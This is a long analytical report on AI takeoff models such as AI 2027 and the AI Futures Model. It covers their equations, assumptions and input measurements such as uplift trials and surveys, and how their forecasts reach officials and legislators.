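# How inaccurate AI takeoff models can mislead strategy and policy, and which safeguards help

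## What takeoff models are and how they reach decision-makers

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff model is a set of equations, or a computer simulation, that uses assumptions about AI research to estimate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of that research. Few groups build such models, and the field is young. Its best-known work is AI 2027, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published with two models in April 2025. The US vice president has read it, and a member of the House of Lords has cited it to a minister.

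Every result from a takeoff model depends on assumptions, such as chip supplies growing at a certain rate or no government stepping in. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell whether those assumptions still hold.

### Takeoff, timelines and diffusion

A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone arrives, and takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves after that. Two people can both expect AI to do all the coding at a leading company by 2030 and still want opposite policies, because one expects superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) to follow within months and the other expects it in the 2040s.

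The forecasts of arrival date and takeoff speed are linked. Eli Lifland, who did much of the forecasting behind AI 2027, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that early arrival and fast takeoff tend to go together. If a modest increase in computing power and better algorithms are enough to automate coding, a modest amount more will probably be enough to complete the takeoff. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo is less sure. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he points out that takeoff could also be extremely fast if the milestone comes late, because vast numbers of chips will have accumulated by then.

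A third matter is diffusion, the spread of AI into use across the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. It cites a survey of AI researchers that shows why the distinction matters. The median answer for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of the questions explains some of that 69-year gap but not most of it, since wording alone can move answers by ten or fifteen years.

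The word "takeoff" has two common meanings. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and counted minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or more as slow. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by economic output. In his slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would mean the world economy growing faster than it ever has on record. An official who hears "slow takeoff" in a briefing could mistakenly conclude that there is little urgency.

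The two measures can also produce different results. A company might go from human-level AI to superintelligence inside its own data centres in under a year, while hospitals and factories had barely begun to use the results. By Bostrom's measure, the takeoff would be over before it had properly started by Christiano's. The models below mostly use a measure like Bostrom's, which suits a security agency better than a finance ministry.

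### The feedback loop

The idea behind the models goes back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026).

Researchers at an AI company use their best current system to write code, run experiments and check results. This speeds up their work, so the next system arrives sooner or is better. That system takes over more of the work, and the cycle repeats. Two things slow this loop. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Experiments also need chips, so if a company suddenly had a million AI programmers but the same data centre, most of them would be waiting for computing time. A takeoff model is an attempt to quantify both the feedback and these constraints, because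 their relative strength determines whether the loop speeds up or fades.

The loop has already begun, with AI helping to do AI research. Toner and colleagues wrote up a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One machine-learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks AI did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading AI company described using AI to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. Both accounts are anecdotes, and the first covers only tasks picked to suit AI. Participants with strong views were split between expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and expecting a plateau much earlier. The workshop's organisers doubted that new data would settle the disagreement, because the two sides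 start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Three models

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model is now mainly of historical interest, though later modellers kept parts of its design. Davidson started with an estimate, anchored on the human brain, of how much computation it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. He then divided AI software and hardware research into many tasks and assumed how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He also made assumptions about the supply of compute and how research effort turns into better software. From these, the model calculated a date for AGI and the time AI would take to get from 20% to 100%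 of the tasks. With Davidson's own settings, the AGI date was 2040. Compute and algorithms then both advanced faster than he had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, the same model with newer data gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

AI 2027 is mainly a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that comes close to automating all of its coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. China steals its AI model, and a committee has to choose between racing on and slowing down. The story then splits into two endings, and nearly everyone dies in one of them. Several supplements support the story, and two of them are the models relevant to this report.

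The timelines supplement took its main input from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The forecasters extended the trend in that horizon, guessed how long a horizon would amount to a "superhuman coder", and allowed for AI speeding up its own development. This produced a range of dates for the superhuman coder's arrival. With middling settings, one version gave January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon came more easily than the last, and September 2028 if it didn't. The takeoff supplement listed milestones from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. The forecasters estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then shortened those times by the speed-up they expected from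 AI at each stage. The result was an estimate of the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence, assuming no growth in compute along the way.

In December 2025 the project replaced both supplements with a single AI Futures Model, which it has kept updating through 2026. The inputs include projections of a leading company's compute and workforce, METR's trend again, and estimates of AI's "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). The simulation has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, when the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends when AI also matches the best human researcher's taste and can do the whole research job. The third runs from there to superintelligence. The modellers run the simulation many times with different settings and get a range of dates and durations, from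 a takeoff lasting months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more chips arrive.

With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project reported a 26% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes under a year, and a 43% chance that it takes under three. Lifland then raised these by judgement to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. It's therefore useful to check whether a figure quoted from the project is the model's output or a person's adjustment of it. Only some of the settings rest on data, and the project describes the rest as intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 settings, and changing just the one that governs whether horizon doublings get easier could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo doesn't trust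 the model that much on timelines, and trusts it less on takeoff speed.

### From equations to decisions

In theory, the route from a model to a decision is simple. The model's equations produce a range of dates, and somebody picks one as the headline. A writer builds a scenario around that date. The scenario reaches officials through a briefing or a tabletop exercise in which they play governments and companies. Finally, someone drafts a law, a budget or a company rule.

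With AI 2027, the order was partly reversed. Lifland told AXRP that the team began drafting in early 2024, using a date close to Kokotajlo's median at the time. The timelines and takeoff supplements came late, when moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. They helped space out the milestones, but mainly explained the team's reasoning. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had slipped to 2028 and Lifland's was later still, though everyone on the team saw 2027 as at or near the single most likely year. The scenario's title gives only 2027, but one co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander, joked about the mismatch in the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*: "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

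The best-documented reader is Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about his forecast in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Douthat's next guest was Vance, who volunteered that he had "actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", according to Metacast's transcript, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Axios' *First look* (2026) gives the paper's title as AI 2027. It is less clear what Vance made of this fast-takeoff scenario, but he evidently did not adopt its forecast for the economy. In the same conversation, he said he expected AI mostly to make workers more productive, and he accepted Douthat's description of this as a relatively slow pace of change. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know,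 because China might not pause too.

A clearer case of citation comes from the House of Lords, where Lord Pitkeathley of Camden Town referred on 22 January 2026 to "the risks highlighted by analyses such as AI 2027" and asked how the government was preparing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister, Lord Leong, pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The exchange shows that a legislator could mention the scenario without explaining it, but not that any policy changed.

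Workshops bring modellers and officials together in person. The July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe included forecasters and people from government and the leading AI companies. Its report, co-written by Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote AI 2027, sets out policy options for making automated AI research more visible to outsiders. In Canada, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a one-day workshop in March 2025 that the think tank ran with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. AI 2027 appeared shortly afterwards, so it wasn't the source of all officials' interest in AI scenarios.

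Forecasts have usually lost much of their detail by the time they reach legislators. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the CCP, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic told members that very powerful systems would arrive "in single-digit years", and gave the short timeline as a reason to let US states act if Congress did not. In that answer he gave no model or conditions for the timeline and did not mention takeoff speed. Models are also only one influence on how legislators imagine AI. At the same hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, announced an AGI Safety Act shortly after playing a clip from *The Matrix*.

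Modellers have also started to propose policy themselves. Axios reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed an international deal to delay superintelligence to 2040, and that Larsen spoke of spreading its development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". The proposal is explicitly based on fear of a fast takeoff. But none of these cases led to a law, budget or company rule that cites a takeoff model. Sarma and colleagues write that takeoff analyses "increasingly shape expectations and investment", which is plausible, but influence on expectations is much harder to document than a citation in a law.

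### What it means to be misled

In the rest of this report, a model misleads someone when that person makes a decision they would not have made had they known the model's conditions and whether those conditions held at the time. This definition does not depend on whether the forecast came true.

Suppose a minister hears that there is a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within two years, understands what the figure assumes, and funds an emergency plan. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in that time, the forecast didn't mislead the minister, who knew it probably wouldn't arrive and funded the plan as a precaution. Now suppose another minister hears the same forecast, thinks it means superintelligence is expected in two years, and funds the same plan, but would have chosen a slower and sturdier programme if someone had explained the figure. The model misled this minister, even if superintelligence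 does arrive within two years.

Misreading a forecast isn't enough by itself to count as being misled either. In a comment on the AI Futures Project post that introduced the new model, one reader complained that a slip "from 2027 to 2031" had lost the forecasters some trust. But the authors' medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario, as Kokotajlo told a different commenter, who had asked about its predictions for January 2027. The reader who complained had plainly misunderstood, but on this definition was misled only if a choice depended on the misunderstanding. Similarly, the interview with Vance establishes that he read the scenario, but not what he knew of its assumptions or whether he decided anything because of it.

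The definition also covers forecasts that are too slow. Suppose an agency took the date 2040 from Davidson's model and put off hiring people who can test AI systems until the mid-2030s. It would have been misled if it didn't know that the date depended on rates of progress that actual progress had already exceeded.

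## The conditions a modelled takeoff depends on

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population figures. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recalled the forecast in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* a month before that date. The date has passed, and world population is a little over eight billion.

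In a hyperbola like this one, population N equals K/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the vertical line and K is a constant, so N grows at a yearly rate of N/K. Doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit in before t*. This assumption was defensible in 1960. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size.

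This relationship broke down in the 1960s, when population growth peaked at around 2% a year. Growth has since dropped below 1%, while the population has more than doubled. The model's good fit could not have revealed this change in advance, because nearly all the data came from centuries in which more people did mean faster growth. A hyperbola that continues to 2026 and one that bends in the 1960s fit those centuries equally well. More data of the same kind would have made the predicted date more precise but not more accurate.

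The simplest takeoff model closely resembles that hyperbola, with AI software in place of people. Its result applies only if several things are true of AI research and stay true after AI takes over the research.

### The growth equation

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, set out the model in its plainest form. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they borrow the equation from the economics of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a company gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then the speed at which A improves is

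dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to labour, so doubling E multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With labour fixed, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. So E = kA for some constant k, and substituting this gives

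dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c stands for k^λ. Dividing by A turns this into a percentage growth rate of c · A^(λ−β). Whether growth speeds up now depends only on whether λ is larger than β, or in other words whether the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

If r is below 1, software keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the date, solve the equation: A^−(λ−β) falls in a straight line from its starting value, and A is infinite when the line hits zero. That happens after a time

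T* = 1 / ((λ−β) · g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Mathematicians call this a singularity or a blow-up.

Chan and colleagues don't expect infinite software. They treat the infinity as a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks otherwise. The claim worth testing is that the equation could hold for long enough to carry AI a very long way. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. Both versions have their threshold at 1, and on current central estimates both come to about 1.39, so they are easy to mix up. In what follows, r always means λ/β.)

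### How far the date can move

Li and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, values that Chan and colleagues obtained by averaging estimates for three subfields of AI research. The starting pace is one doubling every 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast better software cuts the compute needed to train a model of given ability. That is a growth rate of 0.154 a month (ln 2 / 4.5), so T* is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or about 16.7 months.

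If ideas get harder to find somewhat faster, the same formula gives about 65 months with β at 1.30 and no blow-up with β at 1.50.

| β (with λ = 1.40) | r | Blow-up after | Growth in A after 6 months | Growth in A after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.39 | 16.7 months | 3.1 times | 26 times |
| 1.30 | 1.08 | about 65 months | 2.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 1.50 | 0.93 | never | 2.4 times | 5.4 times |

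The three cases are close together for the first half-year, which is one reason an acceleration might be hard to detect early. All these values of r are also compatible with much of the evidence. Even 0.93 lies inside the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields.

Li and colleagues call their figures illustrations, not forecasts, and the results do depend on how the 4.5-month doubling time is defined. In their version, 4.5 months describes the initial pace, and because growth speeds up immediately, the first doubling takes 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the point where modelled growth becomes infinite moves to 19 months. Chan and colleagues use this second definition and calculate that software would be improving at ten times its current speed after about 17 months. Five weeks would then bring as much improvement as a whole year does now.

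A larger problem is the value of λ. The usual theory keeps it at or below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. An average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace. If λ is lowered to 1 while r stays at 1.39, the formula gives 23 months instead of 17. The ratio of λ to β determines whether a blow-up occurs, and the date of the blow-up depends on the difference between them.

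Luck would affect the timing too. Li and colleagues also simulate progress as separate discoveries that arrive at random times. If each discovery improves software by 1%, the blow-up almost always comes after 15 to 18 months. If each one doubles A, the 90% range is 10 to 32 months, even with every parameter known exactly.

### Returns to research

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared these rates in 2025 across several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their report, software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later got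 central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, which Chan and colleagues averaged. The 90% intervals around those estimates run from as low as 0.38 to as high as 3.2.

Some estimates are above 1, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use exactly 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research inputs, including chips as well as people, also triple.

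The estimates may be too high, mainly because they come from years when compute was growing extremely fast. Some software improvements only help much with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the supply of chips stopped growing, part of what looks like software progress would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows.

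One reply is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to growing compute because compute was growing. With a fixed supply, they would look for different ones. The estimates may also be too low. Most of them ignore improvements made after the main training run. They also treat a more able AI as equivalent to a larger number of AIs, which probably understates its contribution. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out an implausible consequence of the standard equation, which is that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

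The intelligence explosion that I.J. Good predicted wouldn't happen if r were below 1, and a value above 1 today is little evidence of how long r will stay there. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, since software can't improve forever on the same hardware, but they don't know how much room for improvement is left before that happens.

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rougher check of whether the loop currently sustains itself. They calculate that it would if one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, made AI research 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of uplift. They think the gain has been rising, so the check is better evidence about the last two years than about the next two.

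### Whether research labour can replace compute

The growth equation leaves out the chips that experiments need. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of the research group Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Research labour, by contrast, would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's systems. How much this workforce could achieve depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments that there are too few chips to run.

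Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input, such as labour, can replace another, such as compute. When it is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute. When it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research, however many researchers there are.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Chan and colleagues interpret the results to mean that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

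The disagreement is over how large experiments have to be. Forethought replies to the compute objection that better algorithms have reduced the compute experiments need, and could continue to do so. This reply holds if small tests reliably predict results in large models, but not if researchers have to test ideas at a fixed fraction of full scale. In that case, the algorithms that let a given test run on less compute also let companies train proportionally larger models, so the tests have to grow too.

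Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, but a small experiment can miss what matters at a scale nobody has tried.

Companies could find out how much their research progress depends on labour and how much on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the labour and compute that research teams get, which would be expensive, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until someone does this, a modeller who leaves compute out of the equation is making an untested assumption that it does not limit progress.

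Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers now get round this limit by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an AI can change a training method and test whether the change helped. In biology, checking an answer often requires laboratory work, which is slower and costs more.

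### Tasks that AI can't yet do

The step from E to kA also assumes that AI does every part of the research. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, any tasks left to people limit the overall speedup. If people still do 10% of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI does the other 90%.

There are two ways around this obstacle to an explosion. Researchers can reorganise their work so that it relies less on the slow tasks, and AI can keep taking over more of them. Tadepalli models both. In his model, a company has a fixed number of chips and staff, and its AI improves in both capability (the share of tasks it can do) and efficiency (the work it does per chip on tasks it can already do).

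With no flexibility between tasks, 90% automation caps research at ten times the human-only level, as in Amdahl's law. With the flexibility that Tadepalli uses, the cap under the same formula is about 370 times, if there is enough AI labour to reach it. The cap also rises each time AI learns to do another task. An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation, but the share of work that only people can do has to keep shrinking fast enough.

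Efficiency also has to improve fast enough. If AI learns new tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Rapid progress in either efficiency or the range of tasks AI can do can't make up for slow progress in the other.

Tadepalli then estimates a separate version of r for capability and for efficiency, both of which must be above 1 for an explosion. He gets 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. Most of the doubt is about efficiency. Explosions happen in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

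Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the 49% is not the overall probability of an explosion.

The probability is conditional on this compute not running short. He also assumes that the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks at a steady rate as AI improves, but the last tasks could be much harder to automate than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on which tasks those would be.

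Uneven automation could also make progress surge and then stall. Suppose that training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. While it lasted, it could pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration.

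### Generation time and delays

In the growth equation, better software speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can speed up research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that a singularity is impossible unless that time shrinks towards zero.

A can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. If every round takes three months, only a finite number of rounds have finished by any given date. Each has added a finite amount, so A is still finite, however large those amounts are. The same is true if the rounds get shorter but never drop below some minimum length. Rounds of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on meet the condition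 because they add up to two years, but rounds of one year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

In two of Ord's examples, the process without a singularity is far more worrying over the next decade than the process with one. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no singularity, but A grows from 1 to a number with more than 600 digits in just over two years. In the second, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and only adds 1/n to A. This process has a singularity, but it is about a century away, and A has only tripled after two years.

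Growth can also be faster than exponential without a singularity even when improvement is continuous. The growth equation doesn't include this case, because any faster-than-exponential growth in it ends in a singularity. Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A · log A, which could arise if each AI researcher became a little more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The percentage growth rate keeps rising forever, but A never reaches infinity. This is a rare special case in continuous models, but when improvement comes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short, Ord expects all faster-than-exponential growth to have no singularity.

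Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a fixed delay. They change the growth equation so that research labour depends on how good the software was a time D earlier, to allow for the time needed to deploy a new system. Over any period of length D, the labour available depends only on software that already exists, so it is finite and A can grow only by a finite amount. The same argument applies to each later period. Any fixed delay, even a single day, therefore rules out a blow-up, whatever the value of r. The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements also feed back instantly.

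But growth is still very fast. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved 100-fold would have improved 10,000-fold about six months later, and 100-million-fold about six months after that. With a one-day delay, the logarithm would double about every two days.

The speed of a modelled takeoff depends partly on how short each round of AI improvement can get. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms would shorten them, and companies can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training run without starting again. Ord agrees that rounds could become much shorter but expects each kind of improvement loop to have a minimum length. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools account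 for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains from rewriting them would probably run out soon. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Tests in the physical world would slow a takeoff further. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) describes a simulation of an agent that always chose the best available experiment. The agent needed about 9 units of time to finish when tests were quick, and about 900 when each took a hundred times as long. Greater intelligence let it skip useless experiments but couldn't make the useful ones faster. Slow physical tests would limit AI research less than drug development, because AI research is mostly digital.

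Ord's best guess is that takeoff would happen in phases. Growth would speed up while automation shortens the rounds, settle into much faster exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and then level off as AI approaches some limit on its abilities.

### Feedback from other sectors

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 compute-centric model, drops that assumption in a 2026 paper with Halperin and two others, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The paper treats the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI might help design better chips, which would run more AI. Growth also feeds back into research, because a richer economy can pay for more of it. In the model, growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome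 diminishing returns.

In their simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Low returns to software research may therefore not rule out an explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the loops must add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 would fade on its own but could still take off if the loops through money, chips and data added another 0.3.

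These wider loops are slower because chip factories and data centres take years to build, while new software can be put to work almost at once. Ord's argument about generation time therefore applies more strongly here. It makes a literal singularity in six years hard to believe, though very fast growth is still believable. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, which leaves open whether it will. Their result, like the others, also assumes that nobody slows development down.

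### Singularity and speed

Since A measures efficiency, a singularity in A would be an explosion in the amount of AI labour and wouldn't necessarily produce a superintelligent AI. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. An unlimited supply of today's kind of AI might still do badly at work where no computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely, in the near term, to accelerate at narrow tasks such as optimising code than across the whole range of useful work. But an AI company could use its extra labour to make AI more intelligent, so Ord regards the efficiency models as something of a lower bound.

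Progress could be fast even without a singularity. In the table's case where r is 0.93, growth gradually fades. But if automating research made progress ten times faster at the start, because the AI workforce is so much larger than the human one, then by the same equation progress would stay above today's pace for almost five years. Software would become ten billion times as efficient in that time if there were that much room for improvement, though some other limit would probably stop it first.

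Companies could also deliberately prevent the singularity by moving AI labour from making AI more capable to other work, such as safety research. Li and colleagues find that moving a constant share only delays the singularity. On the central estimates, the share would have to rise to 47% by the time A had grown tenfold, and to 85% by the time it had grown a thousandfold, to produce steady exponential growth instead. Even then, software would keep improving at its starting pace.

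In the simplest case, AI research speeds up without any feedback. Ord points out that if automation made research ten times faster once, with no further speedup, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace. Safety researchers, companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

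## Measurement errors in the models' inputs

AI already speeds up AI research to some extent, and forecasters project that speed-up forward to estimate when AI will take over the work. They can't observe the speed-up directly, so they rely on trials, surveys and benchmarks that measure something close to it. Measurement error here means the gap between what someone measured and the input a takeoff model requires, which can be wide even when the measurement is accurate. The AI Futures Project, for example, needs to know how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI company, who have AI models that the public can't use. A well-run trial can accurately measure how much public tools speed up volunteers, but that may differ from the speed-up at the company.

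### Trials of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up someone's work, so 2x means twice as fast. METR ran a randomised trial to measure it between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects listed real tasks they had to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

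According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves, and one of the researchers told IBM that the study couldn't explain why. The tools are long out of date, but the misjudgement still matters because most later figures for uplift are people's own estimates.

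METR began a follow-up study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, over more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, or uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x (1/0.82 and 1/0.96). Both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others wouldn't take part at all. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, so the trial's data left out tasks with a potential tenfold uplift. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had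 taken.

Trials like this one get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people who will agree to work without AI, and fewer will agree as it becomes more helpful to them. METR calls its data very weak evidence for the size of any increase in uplift and is redesigning the study.

### Surveys and code counts

Anthropic's staff surveys come closer to measuring the right people using the right tools. In the seven months to April 2026, the average coding uplift that staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x. By the autumn, staff using the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 12x figure came from informal Slack polls and interviews.

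It's hard to know how much to discount these answers. When METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, it found too few respondents, coarse questions and problems with the framing, and concluded that the results were little evidence about overall risk. METR's own survey of AI users suggests that reported gains in speed can also overstate gains in value. The median respondent reported working about 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, possibly because people with AI take on extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing. METR's staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the trial had been.

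Code output can be measured without asking anyone. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone must have raised researchers' uplift above 2x. The calculation also assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before 2025 and that code is no wordier, which is doubtful now that AI writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. OpenAI publishes similar counts for its own staff. In September, it warned in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its overall progress probably lags behind those counts.

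### How uplift moves the date

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project began to give uplift the most weight when it forecasts the Automated Coder, its milestone for the automation of coding. In the simplest version of the method, AI's contribution is uplift minus 1, so that an uplift of 1x counts as no help. This contribution doubles every 5 months until uplift reaches 20x. If u is today's uplift, the wait in months is

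5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

Starting from 2x, for example, the contribution has to grow from 1 to 19. That is about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | METR's later trial, new developers | 44 |
| 1.2x | METR's later trial, returning developers | 33 |
| 2x | Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 |
| 4x | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

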